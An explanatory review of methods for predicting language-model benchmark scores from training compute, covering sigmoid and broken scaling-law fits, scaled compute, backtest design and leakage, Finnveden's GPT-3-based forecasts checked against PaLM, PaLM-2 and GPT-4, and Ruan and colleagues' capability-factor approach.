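# Testing compute-based predictions of language model benchmark scores on later models

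## How is a prediction of benchmark scores from compute made and tested?

Language models are programs that learn to continue text from very large collections of writing. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a known way of marking, and usually report the share that a model gets right. The benchmark MMLU tests a model's general knowledge, while SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can repair real faults in software. As developers use more computation for training, scores tend to rise along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near the maximum. Researchers can therefore fit a curve to the scores of existing models and roughly how much computation went into each, then use it to predict the score of a larger model not yet built.

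Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who compared six forecasting methods, want to know when models will reach critical levels of ability, so that society can prepare. Researchers can test such forecasts without waiting years. In a backtest, they set aside the newer or larger models in an existing collection, fit the curve to the rest, and compare its predictions with the scores of the models they set aside. The result depends a good deal on what they set aside.

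### Estimating the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers often keep the figure to themselves, so forecasters estimate it, usually with a rule that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens needs

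C ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, comes out at about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule leaves out some of the computation, such as the part that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, but these omissions make little difference. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, compared the rule with a fuller count for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate. A wrong guess about a model's size or training data, when the company hasn't disclosed them, can cause a much larger error. The estimate also covers only the main training run on text (pre-training), not later fine-tuning or the computation a model uses while answering.

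Forecasters plot scores against the logarithm of compute because models in one collection can differ by factors of thousands. On that scale, every tenfold increase, or order of magnitude, has the same length. The step from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP is as long as the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴, although the second adds ten times as many operations.

### Why an S-shaped curve

A straight line through benchmark scores would sooner or later pass 100%, and in the other direction it would fall below zero. The usual remedy is a sigmoid, a curve that flattens at both ends:

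y = σ(a + b log C), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here y is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, a moves the curve sideways, and b sets how steeply it climbs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which studies a later stage of training, also uses a sigmoid, fitting it to pass rates because they level off. Work on pre-training typically fits a power law instead.

Rearranged, the formula becomes a straight line:

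ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b log C

The left side is the logit of the score, which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Using the sigmoid therefore means assuming that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies those odds by the same factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the relation in this form for the error rate instead of the score, which only flips the signs.

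The two forms suggest two ways of fitting, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses both. It fits a curve directly to scores on MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) by least squares, and it fits a linear regression to the logits of those scores. The results can differ because the gap between 2% and 4% is about as large on the logit scale as the gap between 50% and 67%, so weak models have much more influence on the regression. The regression also cannot use a score of exactly zero.

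The plain sigmoid runs from 0 to 1, which is wrong for many benchmarks. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25%. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, describe earlier methods with a formula that has a floor γ for lucky guesses:

y = γ + (1 − γ) σ(a + b log C)

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gets the same effect by rescaling the scores first. They subtract the chance score from each score and divide the result by one minus the chance score, so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. They found a benchmark's chance score by averaging the results of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP.

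A ceiling of 100% can also be wrong, because some benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys that keep even a perfect model below it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates both the floor and the ceiling from the data, using y = y₀ + L σ(a + b log C), where y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The ceiling can also be above 1 on benchmarks such as RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where a score of 1 represents a human expert's result. Pimpale and colleagues set its ceiling at 1.67, based on the benchmark creators' estimate of the best achievable performance.

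No theory guarantees that scores follow a sigmoid, with or without these adjustments. A benchmark score is an average over many questions that become easy at different levels of compute, so the shape of the curve depends on the mix of questions. Krajewski and colleagues prefer another S-shaped formula, in which the negative logarithm of the score falls as a power of compute. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers first predicted from compute how much probability a model would give to the correct answers, then used a sigmoid to convert that probability into a score. Krajewski and colleagues object that errors from the two stages compound.

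### Scaled compute

Two models can use the same training compute even if one is large and trained on little text and the other is small and trained on far more. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training uses compute most efficiently when parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of about 1.7 for GPT-3 and 1,875 for Llama 3 8B. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 70B trained on more than ten times the data that Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio recommends. Developers exceed the ratio on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run. But this makes it harder to compare models by training compute, since part of a small model's compute went into text from which it could learn little more.

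Scaled compute corrects for the imbalance. Pimpale and colleagues took the idea from David Owen's 2024 paper on the predictability of benchmarks. It starts from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the losses of more than 400 training runs, where the loss L measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The calculation has four steps.

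1. Put the model's own N and D into the formula to estimate its loss.
2. Subtract E. What remains, ℓ, is the part of the loss that more parameters or more data could remove.
3. Find the cheapest combination of parameters and tokens with the same ℓ. At the cheapest point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as 1% more tokens, which gives N_opt = [A(α + β)/(ℓβ)]^(1/α) and D_opt = [B(α + β)/(ℓα)]^(1/β).
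4. Multiply: scaled compute is 6 × N_opt × D_opt.

Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its raw compute is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula's constants can be taken from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which re-estimated them from 240 data points recovered from a figure in the original paper. With these constants, a balanced model with the same estimated loss would have about 34 billion parameters and 650 billion training tokens, and need only 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The correction therefore moves Llama 3 8B about three quarters of an order of magnitude to the left on the plot.

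The result depends on which fitted constants are used. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that its constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. With the original unrounded constants, the scaled compute of Llama 3 8B is 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than double the other figure. The formula was also fitted to runs of at most about 500 billion tokens, so applying it to 15 trillion is a long extrapolation. Scaled compute is therefore uncertain, but it is still a fairer measure than raw compute for small models trained on many tokens.

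### An invented example

In an invented example, a benchmark has a ceiling of 100% and open questions, so guessing earns nothing. A model trained with 10²² FLOP scores 20%, and another trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 35%. The odds of a right answer are 20 to 80, or 0.25, for the first model and 35 to 65, or 0.54, for the second, so ten times the compute multiplied the odds by about 2.15. If the sigmoid holds, each further tenfold increase multiplies them by 2.15 again. The odds would be 1.16 at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a score of about 54%, and 2.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 71%.

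Now a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and it scores 60%. The prediction was 6 percentage points too low.

Next suppose that the smallest model had scored 17% and not 20%, with everything else unchanged. The odds now grow by a factor of 2.63 at each step, and the predictions shift:

| Training compute (FLOP) | First score 20% | First score 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² (observed) | 20% | 17% |
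| 10²³ (observed) | 35% | 35% |
| 10²⁴ (predicted) | 54% | 59% |
| 10²⁵ (predicted) | 71% | 79% |

A worse result for the smallest model raises the forecast for the largest, because it makes the curve steeper. A difference of three points could easily be luck, since on a benchmark with 100 questions, the standard error of a 20% score would be about four points.

Real fits use more than two models, which helps, but small errors in the fit still grow with distance from the data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) repeatedly estimated a scaling law for the loss, each time from a separate sample of 128 small training runs. The estimates agreed well near the data and diverged further out. Errors in the assumed floor or ceiling of the curve can also grow with distance. If the invented benchmark had a ceiling of 90%, the original two scores would imply 53% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 68% at 10²⁵, so a mistake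 about the ceiling would barely affect the first prediction but would put the second off by three points.

### Fitting the past and predicting the rest

The invented curve passes exactly through both of its observed points. This perfect fit is no evidence that the curve predicts well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two such points. Forecasters need the out-of-sample error, which is the error on models that were not used to fit the curve.

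A formula that fits small models more closely can predict larger models less accurately. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas for the loss with two, three and five adjustable numbers to small models from the Pythia family. The error on these models fell from 4.7% to 2.7% to 2.1%. The error on larger models held back from the fit fell with three adjustable numbers but rose sharply with five. Using artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found in *Ambiguous Fits* that two curves could both be within 1% of the best possible fit and still give very different predictions. At 300 times the compute of the largest run in the data, the curves differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Both papers study loss, which is smoother than a benchmark score, so there is little reason to expect benchmark curves to predict larger models more reliably.

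A test on held-out models can still be too easy. If a researcher holds back models at random, most of them will fall between smaller and larger models used in the fit, so predicting their scores is mostly interpolation. For this reason, *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports random holdouts separately from a test on the runs with the most compute. Krajewski and colleagues also held back the more difficult runs, which were those with more than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and those with the most tokens per parameter. Their average error was 0.9 percentage points on the runs used for fitting and 1.8 on the held-out runs. That is a good result, but all the models came from one laboratory and one recipe.

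When the test uses public models from many developers, the researcher has to define "later" by either compute or release date. With a compute cutoff, the researcher fits the curve to models below some level of compute and tests it on those above, whatever their release dates. Ruan and colleagues set the cutoff at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of Meta's Llama-2-7B, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. With a date cutoff, the researcher fits the curve to models released before a certain day and tests it on those released afterwards.

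Compute cutoffs and date cutoffs test for different weaknesses. A compute cutoff can let recent methods into the fit, because a small model released last month may use the latest training methods. The test then shows little about how accurate the curve remains when methods change. A date cutoff does test this, but it may involve no extrapolation in compute. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded such extrapolation by testing only where the older and newer models overlapped in compute. A forecast about next year's largest model involves both extrapolation to more compute and possible changes in method.

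A curve fitted to all models predicts the average (or, with some methods, the median) score at a given level of compute. It may do this very well and still fall 10 points short of the best new model. But people who worry about dangerous abilities, or hope for useful ones, care mostly about the best model. Pimpale and colleagues therefore fit their direct curves only to the frontier, the models that no earlier model outscores or, if compute is the predictor, that no model trained with less compute outscores. The frontier contains few models, so errors measured on it are noisy. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues use a line that 98% of models should not exceed.

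A test with a single cutoff date may give a good result by luck, so an expanding-window test uses several. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They fitted on the first group to predict the second, on the first two to predict the third, and on the first three to predict the fourth. Each model in the last three groups gets one prediction, made only from older models. With so few models, the windows are short, some only two months, so the test provides little evidence about forecasts over several years.

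### Measuring the error

To summarise many predictions in one number, researchers mostly use one of three averages. Suppose another model, trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, scores 69% on the invented benchmark, where the curve predicted 71%. The two errors are then 6 points and 2 points. The mean absolute error is their plain average, 4 points. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. With scores written as fractions, that is the average of 0.0036 and 0.0004, or 0.002. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of that, 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. The RMSE would equal the mean absolute error if both errors were 4 points, but here it is higher because squaring gives large misses extra weight.

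Papers are hard to compare because they report different error measures. Maia Polo and colleagues report mean absolute errors, Pimpale and colleagues report root mean squared error (RMSE), and Ruan and colleagues report mean squared errors. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to an RMSE of 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Ruan and colleagues chose mean squared error over the more familiar R², the share of variation that a curve explains, because R² becomes unstable when the test set is small.

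None of the three averages shows whether a curve was too high or too low, and all three are hard to interpret without a baseline for comparison. If every model in the test scored between 30% and 36%, a forecaster who ignored compute and always predicted 33% would never be wrong by more than 3 percentage points.

### Leakage

A backtest is valid only if the fit uses information that a forecaster could have had at the cutoff. Leakage, which occurs when the fit includes information from the held-out models, makes the measured errors too small.

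Leakage is easy to overlook when the predictor is a capability factor instead of compute. A capability factor is a single number that summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks, and researchers calculate the weight of each benchmark from a table of models' scores. If the cutoff is the end of 2023 but the table includes models from 2024, the weights depend on scores that nobody had in 2023, even if the curve is fitted only to the older models. Leakage also occurs if the table includes the benchmark to be predicted, because a model's factor is then calculated partly from the score it is used to predict.

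When Pimpale and colleagues tested capability factors, they recomputed the factor at each step using only the data available up to that point, and they left out the benchmark they were predicting. Ruan and colleagues similarly used only the fitting set to compute their factors and fill in missing scores.

Test scores can also leak into a prediction more subtly, through the researcher's choices. Someone who has seen all the scores can pick the formula, ceiling or cutoff that happens to work, without any bad intent. For two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered their compute cutoff to a quarter of its usual value because too many models below the usual cutoff already had near-perfect scores. The reason is sound, but they could only know it by looking at the scores. The best protection is to publish the prediction before the models exist. Ruan and colleagues also did this, publishing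 their fitted formulas in May 2024 and testing them that September on 20 newly released models.

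## How well did curves fitted to GPT-3 predict PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4?

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. It trained eight models of different sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and published the scores of all eight on a wide range of benchmarks. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an early public attempt at such a forecast, Lukas Finnveden (2020) fitted curves to those scores and extended them to models that nobody had built yet. Finnveden added Google's PaLM to the graphs in April 2022, and PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in May 2023.

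### The 2020 forecast

Finnveden plotted benchmark scores against the logarithm of each model's loss, as measured by OpenAI, rather than against model size. OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on the same 300 billion tokens, which was more than was efficient for the small models and barely enough for the largest. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a line fitted to scores against size would have been too flat. Using loss assumes that two models that predict text equally well will also do about equally well on benchmarks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of data and the other is large and trained on little.

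A forecaster also needs to know what a given loss would cost. Finnveden therefore labelled the axis with the parameters, tokens and compute needed to reach each loss, which he worked out from a formula by Kaplan and colleagues:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

The symbols other than N and D are fitted constants. If compute is 6ND, the loss at each level of compute is lowest when the data grows as the 0.74th power of the model's size. Ten times the compute should then be split into about 3.8 times as many parameters and 2.7 times as many tokens.

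The compute labels were rough. Kaplan and colleagues published two sets of constants for the formula, and the set Finnveden didn't use would have multiplied his compute figures by two to five. OpenAI also used about six times as much compute to train GPT-3 as the labels implied for a model with its loss.

To put different benchmarks on one vertical axis, Finnveden rescaled the scores so that chance became 0% and the best achievable score became 100%. Krajewski and colleagues later used a similar scale, but with a perfect score at the top. On a four-option test with a maximum of 95%, for example, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50%. Finnveden often had to guess the maximum. Where he knew how well humans did, he set it about 5% above that, and for translation he picked a number "somewhat arbitrarily". He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and gave each category equal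 weight in the average. This kept arithmetic, which had ten benchmarks, from dominating, but it also meant that a single test of word analogies counted as much as SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight benchmarks.

He fitted both straight lines and sigmoids, and preferred the sigmoids as a middle guess, though he suspected their predictions were more likely to be too low than too high. He fitted no curve to ANLI, a set of questions people wrote to fool language models, because even the largest GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on it. The extended curves suggested that near-perfect scores would take at least three more orders of magnitude of compute, and he thought it more likely than not that five or six would be enough.

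### PaLM

PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022) still fitted the curves only to the GPT-3 models, so PaLM's scores did not affect the prediction.

PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE. It matched the curve in common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, and fell below it on factual questions, Winograd tasks (working out what a pronoun refers to) and cloze tasks (completing a passage). It also improved a lot on ANLI, which Finnveden found unsurprising for a benchmark at the start of an S-curve. The average over all categories was almost exactly on trend.

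Finnveden didn't rely much on that average, because weighting the categories differently would have changed it. He also noted that two years had passed since GPT-3 and that Google claimed to have improved its methods. PaLM should then have done better than a GPT-3 model with the same compute, so matching the old curve was, if anything, a little disappointing.

The way PaLM was plotted may explain part of the shortfall. Google had not reported PaLM's loss, so Finnveden estimated it from the model's size and data, whereas the GPT-3 points used measured losses. GPT-3's loss was slightly higher than the scaling law implied. If PaLM's was too, its points were plotted too far to the right, where the curve predicts higher scores.

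A commenter remarked that PaLM was bound to continue the trend, since Google had scaled it up in much the way that Kaplan and colleagues recommended. That makes PaLM a fairly easy test. It shows that the curves could hold for a larger model built along similar lines, but gives little evidence about whether they hold when developers change their approach.

### From Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's

Developers were about to change how they split compute between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues had just shown, with Chinchilla, that Kaplan's law led developers to build models that were too large and to train them on too little text. They recommended increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many of each. A developer who does this reaches the same loss with less compute, so any forecast that predicts benchmark scores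 from loss should show faster progress.

At first, it was hard to say how much faster. Another commenter overlaid graphs from the Chinchilla paper and estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously taken 10²⁷. Finnveden replied that the comparison left out a correction he had made in 2020, when he chose a version of Kaplan's law that called for more data. The two papers' losses were also not comparable, because the papers used different text and tokenized it differently.

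In the 2023 post he found a way round this. The new horizontal axis was ℓ, the reducible part of the loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with their published constants filled in:

ℓ = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Putting PaLM's parameter and token counts into the formula gives about 0.23. The data term contributes 0.19 of that, so PaLM's main shortfall was too little training text. By the same formula, a model with a better balance of parameters and tokens could have matched PaLM with roughly 30% of the compute.

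Putting the GPT-3 models' 300 billion tokens straight into the new formula would probably have made the small ones look better than they were, because OpenAI's training settings were not suited to that much data. Finnveden instead took each model's measured loss, used Kaplan's law to find the combination of parameters and tokens that would reach it with the least compute, and put that combination into the new formula. The two methods differ in compute by a factor of about four for the smallest models and about 1.6 for the full GPT-3.

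With the new axis, the curves rose sooner even before Finnveden added any new models. He estimated from the redrawn graph that an average normalised score of 90% was about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three.

### PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Finnveden (2023), in his introduction to the *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* series, recommends the third post for the graphs with the most models, but that post also has the least certain inputs. Google kept PaLM-2's size secret, so Finnveden used the figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens from a leak reported by CNBC. These figures fit Google's description, which Willison (2023) quoted, of a model much smaller than PaLM but trained with more compute. To allow for error, Finnveden considered a range of training compute from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

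This time he fitted the curves to both GPT-3 and PaLM. Google had tested PaLM-2 with one worked example in each prompt, so he compared it with the older models' one-example scores, which were generally lower than the scores in his earlier graphs. The pattern across categories was much the same as for PaLM. On average, PaLM-2 was slightly above the curve if its compute was at the bottom of the range and slightly below if it was at the top, so he couldn't have detected a small error in the curve from this test. Google also attributed some of the improvement to careful data selection and a more efficient design, so a good match wouldn't show that compute alone had produced the improvement.

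OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or compute. Finnveden used the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 times GPT-3's compute, and assumed that OpenAI had balanced parameters and data well. OpenAI had published GPT-4 results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in his earlier graphs.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-4 compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level | Above |
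| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending to an everyday scene | On the curve |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Below |
| DROP | Answering questions about a passage, often with arithmetic | Below |

GPT-4's average score was again on trend. Finnveden had expected a higher score because OpenAI had nearly three years to improve its methods and had also fine-tuned the model. He therefore called the result perhaps slightly under trend.

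The comparison covers only four benchmarks, and the best models were already close to the maximum score on them. Near the top of a sigmoid, even a bad compute estimate hardly changes the prediction, so a curve can look accurate when its compute figure is badly wrong. Suppose that ten times the compute doubles the odds of a right answer. If the true compute is twice the estimate, correcting the estimate raises a prediction of 50% to 55%, but a prediction of 90% only to about 92%.

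Finnveden changed the axis and added PaLM to the fit after OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores, so the GPT-4 comparison was also not a test of the original forecast. Nothing suggests that he chose the new axis to improve the match, and the Chinchilla results were a good reason to change it. But of the three comparisons, only the one with PaLM used curves fitted to GPT-3 alone.

### Is a sigmoid the right curve?

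Under the 2023 post, the machine-learning researcher Ethan Caballero objected that sigmoids don't extrapolate accurately, and recommended a formula from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A broken scaling law joins several such lines with smooth bends:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

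y is usually an error rate or a loss, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute or data. The constant a is the error that would remain at unlimited scale, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope of the first line. For each bend, dᵢ sets the position, cᵢ is the change in slope, and fᵢ sets how gradual the bend is.

Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and four rivals to the smaller values of x and compared their predictions for larger ones. Their formula was the most accurate on 15 of 20 language tasks, and no rival won more than two. One of the rivals is a close relative of Finnveden's curve:

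(y − ε∞)/(ε₀ − y)^k = b x^c

In this formula, ε₀ is the error from guessing and ε∞ is the lowest possible error. If k is 1, the formula is exactly a sigmoid in log x. The broken law had the lower error on eight of the ten tests that used tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks.

These results support Caballero's objection, but they come from a different setting. In these tests, x was the amount of training data, and all the BIG-Bench results came from models with 262 million parameters. Finnveden compared models from two companies, some with more than a thousand times as many parameters.

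Finnveden replied to Caballero that the benchmark points looked much too noisy to extend a line through the last few. As a practical compromise, he suggested fitting a separate power law to the scores above about 50%. On this reading, the dispute is about whether early progress, just above guessing, helps predict how fast later models will approach the maximum score. Fitting a plain sigmoid assumes that it does, because one constant sets the steepness at both ends of the curve. Finnveden thought Caballero might well be right that it doesn't.

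*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* supports Finnveden on the noise. In an appendix, Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula to the seven smallest of the same eight GPT-3 models and predicted the results of the largest. This worked on some tasks, but on many others results vary so much between training runs that a good prediction would need considerably more than seven models. A broken law with one bend has six constants to fit, compared with two for a plain sigmoid. Caballero pointed Finnveden to a procedure for choosing the number of bends, in which the forecaster sets aside the largest few models as a check. With only eight models, that leaves very few to fit the curve to.

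The formula also cannot predict a sharp bend from the data before it. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers and found that the error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to about 415. GPT-3's scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling words similarly stayed flat among the smaller models and then rose rapidly. A forecaster who had seen only the flat part could not have predicted the rise with either formula.

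Later work has extended the broken law without removing this difficulty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolations from a single curve, including a broken law, are inherently uncertain. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) lets parameters, data and training settings vary separately, and reports more accurate extrapolations than earlier formulas. With this method, a forecaster might not have to combine size and data into one estimated loss, but would need details that companies such as OpenAI no longer publish.

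### Owen's study of many model families

David Owen's 2024 study applied compute-based curves to a broader collection of models. This account of it relies on three later papers. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen related BIG-Bench scores to scaled compute and found that aggregate performance was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not. Ruan and colleagues note that he pooled public models from different families, even though some families may perform better with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that scores rise roughly along a sigmoid, and for its warning that forecasts are especially hard before the steep part of the curve.

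## Do capability factors predict stronger models better than raw compute?

Models trained with the same amount of compute often get different benchmark scores. GPT-NeoX-20B and Qwen1.5-4B each took about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP to train, but they score 25% and 57% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. A single curve fitted to compute and scores from many developers' models predicts nearly the same score for both, so it must miss at least one of them by about 16 points. Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with capability factors, which they calculated from each model's scores on other benchmarks.

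### From a table of scores to a few factors

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A family is a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at several sizes, such as Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All 77 were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and XWinograd (pronoun puzzles in several languages).

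Models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the others, so the eight columns repeat much of the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress such a table, subtracts each benchmark's average and then finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, PC-1. PC-2 is the weighted sum uncorrelated with PC-1 that captures the most remaining variation, and PC-3 is found the same way, uncorrelated with the first two. PC-1 accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the first three components together account for about 97%.

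| Benchmark | Weight in PC-1 | Weight in PC-2 | Weight in PC-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| ARC | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| HellaSwag | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| WinoGrande | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |
| GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
| XWinograd | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

Every weight in PC-1 is positive, so Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general ability. A gain of 10 percentage points on GSM8K raises PC-1 by 0.055, while the same gain on TruthfulQA raises it by 0.008. PC-2 is high for models that are better at mathematics and programming than their common-sense scores would suggest, and PC-3 mostly reflects programming. The weights depend partly on how widely the models' scores vary on each benchmark, because Ruan and colleagues did not rescale each benchmark's scores to equal spread. A different choice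 of models or benchmarks would give somewhat different factors.

### Why one compute curve fails across families

Within a family, PC-1 rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

PC-1 ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

The subscript f means that each family has its own slope θ and its own starting level ν. Ruan and colleagues plotted this line for 12 families, and it explained at least 94% of the variation in each. A close fit is easier to get with few models, and the Llama-2 line passes through only three. The slopes differ a great deal, with ten times the compute raising PC-1 by 0.52 in the Llama-2 family, 0.43 in Qwen1.5, 0.17 in Pythia and 0.13 in Meta's older OPT family. If the lines continued to 10²⁴ FLOP, Llama-2 would be at 0.64 and OPT at about −0.02. That gap is larger than Llama-2's gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

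Part of the difference in slope may come from the benchmarks. GSM8K and MMLU have the largest weights in PC-1, and weak models of any size score close to the minimum on both. The largest OPT model, with 66 billion parameters, scores only 27% on MMLU. Training data also matters. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 scores 44% on MMLU with about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, while the full BLOOM, a multilingual model, scores 31% with about 330 times as much. Ruan and colleagues point out that Phi's compute figure leaves out the compute other models used to generate its training text.

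To predict a new task, Ruan and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the three components:

y = σ(α + β₁ PC-1 + β₂ PC-2 + β₃ PC-3)

They also allowed for a small adjustment to the minimum score, which most of their fits turned out not to need. The constants α and β are the same for all families. Substituting a family's own line for each component gives back the usual compute curve:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = w_f log C + b_f

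Here w_f and b_f depend on the family. A curve fitted to all families at once has only one w and one b, so it is a compromise between families.

The compromise is especially poor in a test with a compute cutoff, because the mix of families changes at the cutoff. By a count from Ruan and colleagues' list, 29 of the 47 models used for fitting belong to OPT, Pythia, BLOOM, GPT-Neo/J or XGLM, which have the shallowest slopes of the 12 families. Only one of the 30 test models, the full BLOOM, belongs to any of these five. The compute curve was therefore fitted mostly to families that gained little from extra compute, then used to predict families that gained much more. The factors avoid this problem because an efficient model's benchmark scores already reflect its efficiency.

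Ruan and colleagues translate the fitted combination of factors into "Llama-2-equivalent FLOP", which is the compute a Llama-2 model would have needed to be equally capable. For unscrambling words, with this quantity in units of 10²¹ FLOP, the published formula is

y = σ(2.00 log₁₀ C_equiv − 6.11)

A model equivalent to Llama-2-7B, at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, should then score about 9%, and one equivalent to Llama-2-70B, with ten times the compute, about 44%. The unit makes the graphs easier to read, but it can mislead because a model's position on this axis comes from its benchmark scores, not from the compute its developer used.

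### The test on models above the cutoff

The main test used four tasks from BIG-Bench that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning that small models perform at about chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Two are arithmetic, one is unscrambling words, and one is answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues used their lower compute cutoff and left GSM8K out of the factors, because including a benchmark of math problems might have made the arithmetic scores too easy to predict. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1.

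| Task | Mean squared error, factors | Mean squared error, compute | RMSE in points, factors | RMSE in points, compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 0.0040 | 0.013 | 6 | 11 |
| Questions in Persian | 0.0032 | 0.021 | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 0.013 | 0.063 | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 0.0099 | 0.12 | 10 | 35 |

The capability factors predicted scores better than raw compute on every task, with mean squared errors about three to twelve times smaller. The compute curve's errors of 25 or 35 points make it almost useless for the arithmetic tasks. The factors' errors of 10 or 11 points are still large for predicting whether a model will pass a particular threshold, but small enough to show roughly when scores will rise.

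With dozens of models on a common scale of capability, Ruan and colleagues found a smooth but steep sigmoid. A rise that steep looks like a jump when there are only eight models, as in Finnveden's GPT-3 data. Ruan and colleagues could often locate the rise from models that scored only slightly above chance, but they did need some models above chance. They note that the confidence intervals can widen when very few models have begun to improve, as with the questions in Persian.

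A forecaster could not have told from the errors on the weaker models, which were used for fitting, how poorly the compute curve would predict the stronger ones. On the Persian questions, the RMSE for the weaker models was 1.6 points with compute and 1.3 points with the factors. For the stronger models, it was 14 points with compute and 6 points with the factors.

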